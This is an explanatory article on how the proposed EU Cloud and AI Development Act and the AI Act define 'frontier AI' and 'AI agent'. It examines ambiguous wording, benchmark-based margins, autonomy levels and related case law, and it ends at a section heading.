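# Legal definitions of frontier AI and AI agents in EU legislation, and how their wording sets scope

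## How a definition decides which AI systems a law covers

In June 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (CADA), which would be the first EU law to define "frontier AI" and "AI agent". In ordinary use, frontier AI means the most capable current models, and an AI agent is software that carries out tasks by itself instead of only answering questions. CADA is mainly about computing capacity. It would speed up the building of data centres, reduce the EU's dependence on foreign cloud companies and support European AI development. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, must still agree on a text before it becomes law.

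The EU's general law on AI is Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, or the AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024. Its 68 definitions, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces, include neither "frontier AI" nor "AI agent". Two years later, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) revised the Act without adding either term. It inserted definitions of small and mid-sized companies and narrowed one older definition. The revision took effect on 27 July 2026, as the law firm White & Case reported in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

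### The parts of a regulation

CADA and the AI Act are both regulations, which apply directly in every EU member state without national parliaments passing their own versions. The European Parliament, the Council and the Commission share a drafting manual, the European Union's *Joint Practical Guide* (2015), which sets out a standard structure for such texts. The Commission issues delegated acts and guidelines later.

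| Part | What it holds | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Recitals | Numbered reasons for the main rules, placed before the articles | No rules of their own, but they help readers interpret the articles |
| Definitions article | The meaning of terms in this particular law | Binding on how everyone reads the other articles; creates no duty alone |
| Operative articles | Duties, rights, powers and procedures | Binding |
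| Annexes | Technical lists and criteria | Binding, through the article that refers to them |
| Delegated acts | Later Commission measures that supplement the law or change its non-essential parts | Binding, within the power that the regulation grants |
| Commission guidelines | The Commission's own reading of the law | Not binding |

An annex to an EU law must not create rights or obligations that are not in the law's articles. Annex XIII of the AI Act contains criteria for designating a model as one with systemic risk (EU-OSHA, 2024), the Act's class for the most capable general-purpose models. These criteria matter because Article 51 refers to them.

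Delegated acts let the Commission update a law without new negotiations, but only where the law grants that power. In CADA the power covers the annexes and a few other matters, such as rules for audits, but not the definitions. If the wording of "frontier AI" becomes outdated, Parliament and the Council will have to amend it.

Guidelines have the least legal force of these texts. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) state that they are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Companies still have good reason to follow them, because the Commission also enforces the rules on general-purpose models.

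### A definition and what hangs on it

A definition on its own imposes no duties, so under the European Union's drafting guide it must not contain a free-standing command. The guide's example of bad practice is a text on ship safety whose definition of "complaint" ended with an order to keep the complainant's identity from the ship's owner. A reader looking for duties in the operative articles could easily miss that order.

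A law's scope depends on how it defines a term and on the duty or benefit that an operative article attaches to that term. Legislators can change either one without the other. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council changed the duty attached to "AI literacy", which the AI Act defines as the skills and knowledge that people need to use AI in an informed way. Article 4 used to require companies to ensure that their staff had AI literacy. It now requires them to take measures that support its development, but not to guarantee any individual a particular level. The definition stayed the same. The Parliament and Council also narrowed the definition of "safety component", a term that helps determine which AI systems count as high-risk.

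The CADA articles that use the term "frontier AI" direct public support to projects that develop it. Article 9 also obliges the EU and the member states to set aside computing time for selected projects, as far as capacity allows. The AI Act, however, imposes extra safety duties for models with systemic risk. A developer would therefore want its model to meet CADA's definition but not the AI Act's, even if the two definitions turned out to cover much the same models.

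Other defined terms narrow the law's scope further. The AI Act puts many of its duties on the provider, who develops a model or system and places it on the market, and some on the deployer, who uses a system under its own authority for anything beyond personal, non-professional purposes. "Placing on the market" means making a model or system available in the EU for the first time. Adams, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook for people who draft laws, consider such terms to be often as important as the definition of AI.

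### One model, two products

Suppose a company trains a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to compute what is likely to come next in a piece of writing. The model is a component, and on its own it is of little use to anyone who is not a software developer.

Now the company adds a web page with a text box, a record of the conversation and some filters. The resulting chatbot is legally an AI system, meaning the usable product built around one or more models. Under recital 97 of the AI Act, a user interface is one of the components that distinguish a system from a model alone.

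The company can also connect the same model to a programmer's computer. When the user asks it to fix a bug, the model writes a request to open a file, the surrounding software opens the file, and the contents go back to the model as new text. The model then writes a correction, requests that the program be run, and uses any error message to revise the correction until the program works. Each request is a function call, and the practice is called tool use. Most people would call this coding assistant an AI agent. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* page finds broad agreement that, at a minimum, an agent takes in information from its environment and acts on it in ways that may affect that environment. Such an agent is normally still an AI system, so the rules on AI systems apply to it.

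The coding assistant also has more autonomy, in that it takes many steps without a person approving each one, whereas the chatbot waits after every answer. The AI Act's threshold for autonomy is low, though. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a system has "some degree of independence of action" if it produces an output that no person has controlled or exactly specified, even if a person typed in the request, so the chatbot is autonomous too. The guidelines exclude software that only follows rules written entirely by people, so a program that deletes every message from a list of addresses is not an AI system, but a spam filter that has learned from labelled e-mails is.

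Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is a property of the model, so the chatbot and the coding assistant built on the same model have the same figure, although only the coding assistant can delete a company's files. A law that defines its scope by compute alone therefore treats the two products the same way.

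The split between model and system also determines who has to comply. If a second company builds the coding assistant on the first company's model, the first company is the model's provider and the second is the system's provider. A bank whose programmers use the assistant at work is a deployer.

### Ways to define an advanced model

Lawmakers can single out the strongest models by the inputs used to train them, usually compute. The AI Act sets a training compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Developers can estimate before training ends whether a model will exceed it, and nobody has to test the model.

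Definitions can also depend on what a model can do. Under the AI Act, a "general-purpose AI model" must be capable of competently performing "a wide range of distinct tasks". Anyone applying this wording has to run tests, or at least judge what counts as competent and how wide the range must be.

Some capability tests compare a system with the best existing models. The AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed what the most advanced general-purpose models have shown, and whether a system counts as "frontier AI" under CADA depends on how close it is to the state of the art.

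Size is a different kind of criterion because it describes the company or its audience more than the technology. The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, has special rules for services with at least 45 million monthly users. Adams and colleagues liken the AI Act's compute threshold to this figure because both serve to pick out a handful of large companies. An AI law could use a developer's revenue for the same purpose.

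Finally, an authority can decide case by case. The Commission may designate a model as having systemic risk, and it says the model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. Under CADA, it could recognise "frontier AI priority projects" by a formal decision. Many laws combine several of these methods. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), a paper on how the Act applies to agents, describes the systemic-risk class as models that are above the compute threshold or designated by the Commission. The paper also treats "foundation model" as a technical term with no legal force of its own.

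A compute threshold stays fixed until someone with the authority changes it, and more models cross it as training runs grow. A test that compares a model with the best existing ones gets harder to meet as those models improve. A model can therefore meet the test at release and fail it a year later, without changing, because competitors have overtaken it.

CADA takes its definition of "AI system" from the AI Act. Under the European Union guide, such a cross-reference is dynamic unless the text provides otherwise, meaning that it includes later amendments to the other law. Since CADA describes an AI agent as an AI system or a coordinated set of them, a change to the AI Act's definition of "AI system" would also change CADA's definition of agents.

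A law's scope also depends on how a definition combines its conditions. Some conditions are cumulative, meaning that all of them must be met. To become a frontier AI priority project under CADA, for example, a project must be pioneering and focus on frontier AI, involve at least three member states, and draw on computing time that those states pool. Other conditions are alternatives, so meeting one is enough. A part of a product is a "safety component" under the AI Act if it performs a safety function or if its failure would endanger people or property. A definition can also mention features that are optional. The AI Act describes an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and because of the word "may", a system that never learns anything after its release can still qualify.

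### Too wide and too narrow

A definition is over-inclusive if it covers cases outside the law's target. The European Parliament and Council concluded that their original definition of "safety component" was so unclear that it risked putting AI systems in the high-risk class without good reason. They explained in the recitals that software which only makes a product more convenient or efficient does not perform a safety function.

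An under-inclusive definition misses cases that the law was meant to cover. *AI Agents Under EU Law* notes that a frontier model could be too specialised to count as a general-purpose model under the AI Act. A hypothetical example is a model that designs proteins better than any other and does nothing else. If the aim is to supervise every model with dangerous abilities, a definition that requires a wide range of tasks would wrongly exclude this one. A definition can be both under-inclusive and over-inclusive.

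### How drafters and judges treat defined words

The European Union guide tells drafters to define a term when it has several meanings, or when the law needs a wider or narrower meaning than the usual one. The definition must not contradict the ordinary meaning of the word, and the term must keep the same meaning throughout the law and, as far as possible, in other laws on the same subject. The wording must also keep its meaning when translated into every official language, so the guide warns against jargon and fashionable words.

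The guide says that later articles may not extend a law beyond the scope set in its opening article. If that article limits the law to vehicles with a top speed of 25 km/h or more, a later article may contain a rule that applies only to vehicles that can reach 50 km/h. It may not contain one for vehicles with a top speed of 20 km/h, because their manufacturer may well have stopped reading after the opening article. The guide acknowledges that simplicity and precision often conflict and leaves the drafter to balance them. It also warns negotiators who settle a dispute with deliberately vague wording that the Court of Justice may interpret unclear provisions restrictively, which can produce the opposite of what they wanted.

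When judges interpret a provision of EU law, they consider its wording, context and purpose, which can support different readings. VATupdate's *C-238/22 (LATAM) vs C-180/22 (Mensing II)* (2023), a comparison on a tax news site, describes two judgments where this happened. In LATAM, an airline had told a passenger in advance that she would not be allowed to board. A strict reading of the regulation gave her no compensation, but the Court ruled that the airline had to pay because the regulation's purpose was to protect passengers. In Mensing, a tax case, the Court accepted that the rules distorted competition but applied them as written. It held that it cannot depart from a provision's meaning when that meaning is "absolutely plain" from the wording (quoted in VATupdate, 2023).

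If a law does not define a word, judges start with its everyday meaning and then consider context and purpose. An EU court did this with "bad faith" in trade mark law, in a judgment available on the legal database Lexploria. Courts will need to interpret parts of CADA the same way, because its two new definitions use terms it does not define, including "state of the art" and "autonomy".

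## "Frontier AI" in the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

CADA is mostly industrial policy. The European Commission justifies it by pointing to the European cloud market, where three companies from outside the EU control more than 70% of the market. The share of European providers fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed there. The Commission wants to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years. It also wants public bodies to run their most critical work on cloud services that no foreign government can search or interrupt. Frontier AI takes up a few articles in Title II, which covers research and development.

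CADA has two legal bases in the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 114, which lets the EU harmonise national laws to keep the single market working, supports the rules on data centres and cloud services. Article 173(3) lets the EU help industry to compete but rules out harmonising national laws. Recital 8 places the Cloud and AI Leadership Initiatives, the support programmes that include frontier AI, under Article 173(3). The term "frontier AI" therefore belongs to a part of the law that can offer support but cannot harmonise national rules. By contrast, the AI Act, which imposes duties on developers, rests mainly on Article 114.

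Parliament presented a report on the proposal on 11 November 2026 (Euronews, *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA*, 2026). Its members want the act to give Europe more control over essential technologies and help European technology companies grow (Euronews, *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure*, 2026). Cattan (2026), in *The European Parliament Takes a Step From 'AI First' Toward 'People First'*, describes a Parliament report on the act as pushback against the Commission's "AI first" principle that organisations should consider AI whenever they face a new problem.

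The European Commission's proposal was still going through the legislature on 18 November, when Parliament's research service updated its briefing. The objections in that briefing come mostly from outside the EU and concern access to the cloud market. The European Economic and Social Committee is drafting an opinion on the proposal. René Jansen is also consulting interested parties for an opinion from local and regional governments, according to the European Committee of the Regions' *Stakeholder consultation on Cloud and AI Development Act* page. Parliament and the Council can still change any definition before they agree on the text. The act would apply one year after it enters into force.

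### Models and the products built on them

Article 2(4) of the European Commission's text defines frontier AI as "AI models or AI systems built upon such models", followed by two conditions. One is the ability to handle "a wide variety of tasks", and the other is a level of performance that must "approach, reach or exceed" the current state of the art. The definition covers both a model on its own and a product built on one, but is less clear about which of the two must meet these conditions.

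Suppose a start-up pays for access to another company's leading model and sells a tool built on it that checks rental contracts. If the conditions describe only the underlying model, the tool counts as frontier AI even though it does a single job. If they also apply to the system itself, the tool does not qualify, because it does not perform a variety of tasks.

In the opposite case, a team connects several ordinary models, has them check one another's work, and gets results close to those of the best single model. None of the component models is near the state of the art, so the system qualifies as frontier AI only if the conditions apply to systems in their own right.

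The grammar supports both readings. The conditions come after both nouns, which suggests that they apply to both models and systems. But "such models" would normally mean models that meet the conditions, and if the conditions apply to both, "such" adds almost nothing. All official language versions of an EU law have equal authority, so a version in a language with stricter grammatical agreement could resolve the ambiguity. The draft also still has numbering errors. Article 2 skips from point 22 to point 25, and two articles are numbered 44. The lawyers who revise EU legislation before adoption may well fix this sentence too.

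Under both readings, a European product built on an American model can be frontier AI, because it doesn't matter who made the underlying model. Such a product would still be a poor candidate for support. Under Article 4(3), the EU is to support projects that develop frontier models and systems "as strategic assets", partly to reduce dependence on foreign technology (recital 16).

### What counts as a wide variety of tasks

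The condition excludes a model that does only one task, however well. The European Commission proposes no minimum number of tasks, and any count depends on how finely someone divides the work. Finding flaws in software could count as one task or as several, such as reading code, writing a program to exploit a flaw and explaining the danger to the people who have to fix it.

Article 4(3) names cybersecurity as a key sector for frontier AI projects. A government might want to fund a model that only defends computer networks, but that model is not frontier AI on a strict reading of "wide variety".

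Other parts of Article 4 support the strict reading. Models for particular industries come under a separate heading, industrial AI, and robots and self-driving vehicles come under physical AI. If variety within a single sector were enough to qualify as frontier AI, the best models in those two groups would also qualify, and the separate headings would have little purpose. Under the strict reading, a cybersecurity project would have to build a general model first, or start from one, and adapt it to security work.

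### How near a model must come

"Reach" is the easiest of the three verbs to interpret, because a model reaches the state of the art when it equals the best model. "Exceed" is odd, because a model that exceeds the state of the art becomes the state of the art as soon as people know about it. It makes most sense for a planned model or one that its developer has only just finished. A model that does neither has to qualify by "approaching" the state of the art, and the draft sets no margin for how close it must be.

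Public test results show how much depends on the missing margin. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines many tests into a single score, the Intelligence Index. In November 2026, it gave Anthropic's leading model a score of 65 in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. It gave Meta's Muse Wonder 44 and the much cheaper Muse Ember 36 in *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36*. The table adds an invented European model with a score of 40 and applies four possible margins, none of which comes from CADA.

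| Score needed to "approach" the best model | Cut-off | Muse Wonder (44) | Invented European model (40) | Muse Ember (36) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the top score | 58.5 | Out | Out | Out |
| Two-thirds | 43.3 | In | Out | Out |
| 60% | 39 | In | In | Out |
| Half | 32.5 | In | In | In |

In ordinary speech, few people would say that a model scoring 44 approaches one scoring 65. This usage favours a demanding margin, which all three lower-scoring models would fail. An official who wanted to support the European model could still defend a margin of 60%, because the definition does not rule it out.

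The percentages are also less precise than they look. The gap between scores of 44 and 65 depends on which tests the firm includes and how hard they are, so it does not mean that one model is two-thirds as capable as the other. An assessor could instead ask how many months ago the best model was at the level of the one under review, or use rank, for example the ten best models in the world, and each method would produce a different list.

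The choice of task matters as much as the margin. In *Muse Wonder*, which introduced the models of that name in October 2026, Meta claimed state-of-the-art results on agent tasks. A model can therefore be state of the art for one kind of work and well behind on a general index. Cost also complicates the comparison, since Muse Ember costs about a fiftieth as much per task as Muse Wonder and a buyer with a small budget might call it state of the art at its price. The definition refers to both a wide variety of tasks and closeness to the state of the art, but it does not specify whether a model must be close on all of those tasks, on average, or only on some.

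The word "current" also means that the cut-off moves with the top score. Under the two-thirds margin, Muse Wonder qualifies with a score of 44, but it would no longer qualify if the top score rose above 66. A two-point gain by a competitor would be enough for that to happen.

### Whose state of the art, and on what date

If the comparison were only with European models, the best European model would always be frontier AI, however far it lagged behind the rest of the world, and the condition would mean little. The recitals of the European Commission's draft also suggest a worldwide comparison. Recital 16 refers to a competitive edge in the global digital economy, and recital 27 says the Leadership Initiatives should aim "to go beyond the current state of the art". The EU would gain little by surpassing its own current level if others had done so years before.

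The definition does not mention release or sale, so a model that a company uses only internally could in principle set the standard. In practice, an assessor can compare a candidate only with models whose performance is known, so even a much stronger internal model would not affect the test until the company released it or published its results.

The draft also specifies neither a test nor who would do the measuring. The Commission would have to do it when deciding which projects to recognise, probably with help from outside experts. Recital 30 mentions an AI Observatory that is to monitor technological developments and supply indicators, but the indicators are meant for judging AI's impact in particular sectors, and no article connects them to the definition of frontier AI.

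EU courts normally judge a Commission decision on the facts at the time it was taken, so the natural date for comparing a model with the frontier is the day of recognition. This works badly for a project because its model does not exist yet. Suppose a consortium promises a model that would score 65, the top score of November 2026, and needs two years to build it. If the best model scores 100 by the time the consortium finishes, the consortium will have kept its promise with a model at 65% of the frontier. To recognise only projects that will end up near the frontier, the Commission would have to forecast the progress of both the consortium and its competitors.

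The draft also leaves open what happens to a frontier AI project that falls behind. Article 14 lets the Commission withdraw the status of a data centre project that no longer meets the criteria, and ties the length of that status to the project's expected lifetime. Article 8, which covers frontier AI projects, has neither provision.

### What a project gains

Claude Fable 5.2 is frontier AI on any reading, but this gives Anthropic no new duties or rights under CADA. Article 3 of the European Commission's draft makes progress in frontier AI one of eight operational objectives of the Leadership Initiatives, which pursue it under Article 4(3) by supporting pioneering projects. Article 6 organises the work into "grand challenges", large programmes listed in Annex I. The third is the relevant one for frontier AI priority projects.

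Besides meeting the conditions on pioneering work, three member states and pooled computing time, a priority project must come through an open call and support that third challenge. The applicant must be a European digital infrastructure consortium (a legal entity that member states form for joint digital projects) or another body eligible for EU funding. The Commission "may" recognise a project that meets these criteria, so meeting them does not create a right to recognition.

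These criteria probably exclude more applicants than the definition does. A company with the best model in Europe would not qualify with the backing of only two governments, while a consortium with three governments and a credible plan could qualify without having a model. Article 8 also loosens the test by requiring a focus on "frontier AI technologies", whereas Article 2(4) covers models and systems. Applicants working on training methods or software for linking supercomputers might therefore argue that their project scales up frontier AI technologies.

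The main benefit is computing time under Article 9. The EU and the member states "shall ensure" it for priority projects, but they only "shall endeavour" to provide enough for industrial, physical and public sector AI. An applicant with a large model for a single industry would therefore gain from having it classified as frontier AI.

The EU must also at least match the computing time that member states contribute, up to the limit of its own share of the supercomputers of the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, a public partnership that buys and operates such machines. If three countries together gave a project 10 million processor hours, the EU would add at least another 10 million from its share, if enough remained. Recital 35 is slightly less generous than the article, since it provides for the EU to match contributions "on a proportional basis". The recitals also protect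 projects that already have computing time on these machines, so a priority project cannot simply displace them.

CADA itself would provide little new money. According to its financial statement, it would cost the EU budget about €34.6 million from 2028 to 2034, excluding activities funded by fees. More than two-thirds of this is for staff. Funds to train a frontier model would have to come from the member states, private investors or other EU programmes, such as the research programme Horizon Europe.

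The duties in this part of the act fall on governments. Each member state would have to adopt a national cloud and AI strategy within a year of the act's entry into force and set up centres that help organisations use AI. States where companies are building data centres would also have to designate zones with faster permits. *CADA*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank, finds virtually no obligations for companies in Titles II and III and compares those titles with America's AI Action Plan and Japan's AI Promotion Act. Title IV, on cloud services for the public sector, does set rules for companies. For instance, a provider that wants one of the three higher levels of recognition must not let foreign companies train AI systems, frontier or not, on data from its service.

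Recital 16 of the European Commission's draft mentions a capacity to "develop and govern" frontier AI and refers to safety standards. The articles that use the term "frontier AI" deal only with development, so a developer has to look to the AI Act for safety duties.

### "State of the art" in other laws

Lawmakers have used the phrase "state of the art" for decades, usually to set the standard an organisation must meet rather than to decide whether a law applies to it. Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, requires organisations to protect the data they hold with appropriate security measures, "taking into account the state of the art", the cost of the measures and the risk to the people concerned. A hospital that stores patient records under an outdated form of encryption may be in breach of Article 32, but it is still subject to the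 GDPR because it handles personal data.

Article 8 of the AI Act similarly requires developers of high-risk systems to meet the Act's requirements in the light of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", while other provisions determine which systems are high-risk. In both laws, the state of the art sets the standard that those already covered must meet, whereas CADA uses it to define "frontier AI", so a model that falls behind no longer meets the definition.

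The best-known judicial account of such standards comes from Germany. In 1978 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on the licensing of a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. The Atomic Energy Act required precautions in line with the state of science and technology, and a lower court doubted that the legislature could leave so much open. The Constitutional Court accepted the wording. It compared three standards that German laws use:

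- **Generally accepted rules of technology.** An authority only has to find out what most practitioners accept, which is fairly easy, but the law then lags behind new developments.
- **State of the art.** The law moves to the front of technical development, because a method need not have won general acceptance. Authorities and courts then have to enter the disputes of engineers to decide what is technically necessary and suitable.
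- **State of science and technology.** Precautions must follow the latest scientific knowledge. If engineers cannot yet build what that knowledge requires, the authority must refuse the licence.

The Court favoured open wording because a legislature cannot foresee how a technology will develop, and detailed rules that need constant revision might protect people less well than a standard that changes as knowledge advances. The same reasoning supports a definition of frontier AI that changes over time, since any fixed score would soon be out of date. But the Court's warning about the state of the art also applies, because the Commission would have to take sides on benchmarks, which researchers disagree about at least as much as engineers disagree about reactors.

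Patent law is closer to CADA because it also uses the state of the art to decide what qualifies. An invention is new only if it is not already part of the state of the art. The European Patent Convention, a treaty separate from EU law, defines that as everything made available to the public before the date of filing, without limiting it to any country. This one sentence sets the date, the geographical reach and whether secret work counts. CADA's drafters could have settled the same points almost as briefly.

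### The case for loose wording

The Future of Privacy Forum writes that Article 2(4) "loosely defines" frontier AI, and finds the terminology for AI agents in the paragraph after it more precise. The description is fair, but loose wording does less harm in a funding law than in a law with penalties. A company that might be fined needs to know in advance whether a rule applies to it, whereas an applicant for computing time can submit a proposal and wait for the answer. If the definition is too wide, the other criteria still limit which projects qualify, and the worst result is that public money is spent on a weak project.

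European developers would also be applying because they are behind and want to catch up. Requiring 90% of the top score in advance would exclude most of the projects the act is supposed to help, while "approach" lets the Commission support a group that is still some way behind the frontier. The Future of Privacy Forum adds that Europeans may accept measures to promote AI more easily because the AI Act's safety rules already exist. On that view, a loose definition in CADA does not weaken anyone's protection, because the AI Act applies to the resulting models.

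The argument is weaker where public computing time is scarce, because giving time to one project leaves less for others. Rejected applicants have few grounds for complaint if the test is not fixed. EU courts give the Commission wide discretion in complex technical assessments and usually intervene only when it has made an obvious error, which would be hard to show with wording this open. The Commission could favour a politically attractive consortium over a technically better one and describe both as approaching the frontier.

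Other parts of the European Commission's draft are more exact. Cloud providers that want to sell to public bodies must meet detailed criteria in Annex II, and auditors check compliance at the higher levels. The Commission must review those criteria at least every 18 months. The draft could treat frontier AI similarly, with a general definition in Article 2 and the choice of tests, the margin and the date in an annex.

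The Commission could use its power to amend the annexes to rewrite the third grand challenge in Annex I, within the objectives of Article 4. This could raise or lower the standard for priority projects without changing the definition. The first full evaluation of the act is due only four years after it enters into force, so applicants would probably learn more about what "approach" means from the annex and the calls for projects than from Article 2(4). However, if a later law used the definition to impose duties, developers would need the definition itself to be precise.

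## "AI agent" in the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

Whether a product is an AI agent depends only on the product itself, unlike a model's status as frontier AI, which depends on how good its competitors are. Article 2(5) of the European Commission's text defines an AI agent as "an AI system or a coordinated set of AI systems" that meets five conditions. It must perceive its environment and "act upon" it, have "a degree of autonomy", pursue "specific goals", use tools "as needed" to pursue them, and "adapt to changing inputs and contexts".

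An AI agent must meet all five conditions, so each could in principle exclude some systems. But CADA takes its definition of "AI system" from the AI Act, and that definition already refers to autonomy, objectives and influence on an environment. If every AI system already meets a condition, that condition doesn't narrow the class of agents.

The opening words do exclude models on their own, because an agent has to be a system. A model trained to operate a web browser is therefore not an agent until someone builds it into a product. The definition of frontier AI covers both models and systems.

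### Where the wording comes from

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published a working paper on agents in February 2026. Its definition, as quoted in Inria Chile (2026), matches Article 2(5) of CADA from "perceive" to "contexts" except for one comma. The Commission published CADA less than four months after the paper and very probably copied the phrase. It replaced the OECD's opening word, "systems", with the reference to AI systems and coordinated sets of them.

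The phrase began as a description of common usage. The OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* identifies the features that existing definitions mention most often and maps them onto the OECD's definition of an AI system. According to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, a trade-press account, the paper reviewed 18 sources, all of which mentioned objectives and outputs, while only four mentioned data or input. The AI Act's definition of an AI system closely follows the OECD's, so the overlap in CADA is not surprising. The Commission added a description of agents, organised by the features of AI systems, to a definition that already had those features.

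The "perceive and act" wording is much older. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard university textbook since 1995, calls an agent anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators, such as motors. For a program, reading keystrokes counts as perceiving and showing text on a screen counts as acting. Russell and Norvig wanted a way to compare very different programs, and they cautioned that the concept is a tool for analysing systems. It does not divide the world into agents and non-agents, whereas a legal definition must.

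Tech Brew's *What is an AI agent* (2025) describes a 1990s survey that defined agents as things that sense and act in an environment and pursue an agenda over time. The researchers admitted that this definition was broad enough to include thermostats and bacteria. CADA's definition excludes bacteria because an AI system must be machine-based, but it still covers some thermostats.

### Perceiving and acting

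An ordinary thermostat follows a rule that a person wrote, turning the heating on below a set temperature, so it is not an AI system and cannot be an agent. Whether a learning thermostat is an AI system depends on how it learns. The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act exclude programs that do no more than basic statistics, such as predicting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. A thermostat that averages its owner's past settings is probably outside the definition for the same reason. One that combines weather forecasts, meter readings and the household's habits resembles the guidelines' example of an AI system that estimates energy consumption. It also reads a sensor and controls a boiler, so it perceives and acts.

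A similar distinction applies to robot vacuum cleaners. A simple one turns around whenever it hits a wall. A newer one may use a camera and a trained neural network to recognise a cable and steer around it, which makes it an AI system that perceives and acts. It might also count as physical AI, which recital 17 of CADA describes as AI that perceives its physical surroundings and carries out "complex actions" in them.

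"Perceive" excludes almost nothing, because an AI system needs input anyway, but "act upon" could exclude many systems. Under the AI Act, it is enough that a system's output "can influence" an environment, and a prediction can do that through the person who reads it. For example, a program that estimates the risk that a borrower will default is an AI system even if a bank employee makes every lending decision, but it does not act in the ordinary sense of the word. The guidelines make a similar distinction, explaining that a recommendation becomes a decision if software applies it automatically. On this reading, forecasting and scoring tools that only inform people are not agents.

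The textbook reading is wider. If showing text on a screen counts as an action, every chatbot acts, and so does the program that shows the bank employee a number. The condition would then exclude almost nothing. The narrower reading fits the draft's purpose better, since recital 21 is about systems with "autonomous execution capabilities". But under that reading, it is unclear whether the chatbot that sometimes searches the web meets the condition. A search retrieves information without changing the web, so an assessor would have to decide whether sending the query counts as an action.

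### A degree of autonomy

The AI Act's own threshold for autonomy is so low that every AI system meets it, and "a degree of" sets no higher minimum.

The OECD paper contains a scale that could have supplied one. PPC Land lists the scale's four levels of "action autonomy", and the table applies them to an invented assistant that handles a company's invoices.

| Level | What the assistant does | Agent under Article 2(5)? |
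|---|---|---|
| No action | Recommends which invoices to pay, and an employee pays them | Probably not, because it does not act |
| Low | Prepares a payment and sends it once an employee approves | Probably |
| Medium | Pays unless an employee stops it | Yes, if it meets the other conditions |
| High | Pays without any employee being involved | Yes, if it meets the other conditions |

If the Commission had written "without a person approving each action", the class would start at the medium level. That wording would be clearer but easier to avoid. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. A developer could take a product out of the class by adding a confirmation button, even if users clicked it without reading. The same coding assistant would be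 an agent for a programmer who had switched off the approval step but not for a colleague who had left it on.

The OECD paper also distinguishes autonomy from agency, which it describes as forming goals independently, reasoning over long periods and adapting strategy. It gives a thermostat as an example of autonomy without agency. The sentence that the Commission copied requires only autonomy.

### Tools, goals and adaptation

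"As needed" can mean that a system uses a tool if the task calls for one. The condition would then exclude nothing, because a system that never needs a tool would still qualify. The phrase can also mean that the system itself determines when it needs a tool, in which case it must have at least one and some choice about using it. Australia's guidance is firmer on tool use. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Background* page describes an agent as carrying out its actions through "APIs or other tools" (APIs are interfaces through which programs send each other requests).

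CADA does not define "tool" either. AI developers mostly use the word for outside software that a model can call, such as a search engine or a payment service, but in everyday speech it also covers a vacuum cleaner's brush. Only the developers' meaning, combined with the requirement of choice, would exclude household appliances from the definition.

The same combination affects whether office software counts as an AI agent. An insurer's program might receive claims by e-mail, use a language model to assign each one to one of five categories, and forward it to the matching department. The program would take in information, act without anyone's approval and have a specific goal. But a programmer would have fixed the order of the steps, and the model could not decide to look up the customer's policy or ask for a missing photograph. This workflow is an AI agent if tools are optional or if forwarding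 counts as using one, but not if the system has to choose its tools.

The goals condition is weak, because AI systems already have "explicit or implicit objectives". "Specific" might exclude objectives that one can only infer from a system's behaviour, but a user's request gives almost any product a specific goal. Other definitions are stricter because they refer to complex goals, and a goal such as keeping a living room at 21°C is specific but not complex. Inria Chile quotes a technical survey that refers to "complex goals with minimal human intervention", and *The Term ‘Agent’ Has Been Diluted* (2025) quotes a formula, borrowed from OpenAI, about complex goals in complex environments.

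"Adapt" is the only word that could make Article 2(5) too narrow. In the AI Act, "adaptiveness" is optional and means that a system keeps learning while in use. If "adapt" had the same meaning in CADA, this learning would be required. Most coding assistants would not meet the requirement, because the model inside them does not change as they work, but the learning thermostat would. The Commission is unlikely to have intended that. At the other extreme, "adapt" could mean simply giving different outputs for different inputs, which every useful AI system does. An intermediate reading fits agents best, under which a system adapts if it changes its next steps when something unexpected happens, as a coding assistant does when a test fails. The insurer's workflow would probably not adapt in this sense, since it follows the same route whatever happens.

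The definition's grammar leaves it unclear whether "adapt" is something the system must be able to do, like perceiving and acting, or one of the purposes for which it uses tools. On the second reading, adapting is hardly a separate condition.

### A definition built on the loop

Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared eleven legal and policy texts with the technical documentation of six AI developers and concluded that agents are distinguished by how they are built. They reject the idea that autonomy is a matter of degree. An ordinary chatbot's model runs once and returns an answer, while an agent's model runs in a loop, like a coding assistant that reads each error message before its next attempt. In their view, a leading model that only writes text has no agency, but a smaller, older model has a lot if it runs in such a loop and can change a database. This is a good reason for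 CADA to define agents without a capability test.

A law could define an AI agent by the loop in which a model selects tools, receives the results and uses them to decide what to do next. An assessor could check for this loop by inspecting the software. The definition would cover the coding assistant but not the insurer's workflow. It would also cover the chatbot if the chatbot could read its first search results and decide to search again.

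A definition based only on a loop of measuring and acting would include thermostats, so the law would also need to require a choice between tools. Developers could also easily avoid a definition tied to one construction. For example, a model could write a single script that deletes a thousand files without any further decision by the model. This process has no loop, but CADA's vaguer phrase "act upon" covers it.

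Osmond and Jego's own proposed definition also leaves the scope unclear. It refers to "minimal human intervention", which is again a question of degree, and it describes an agent as operating within its instructions and guardrails. On a literal reading, a system that broke through its guardrails would stop being an agent just when regulators would most want the law to apply.

### Where one agent ends

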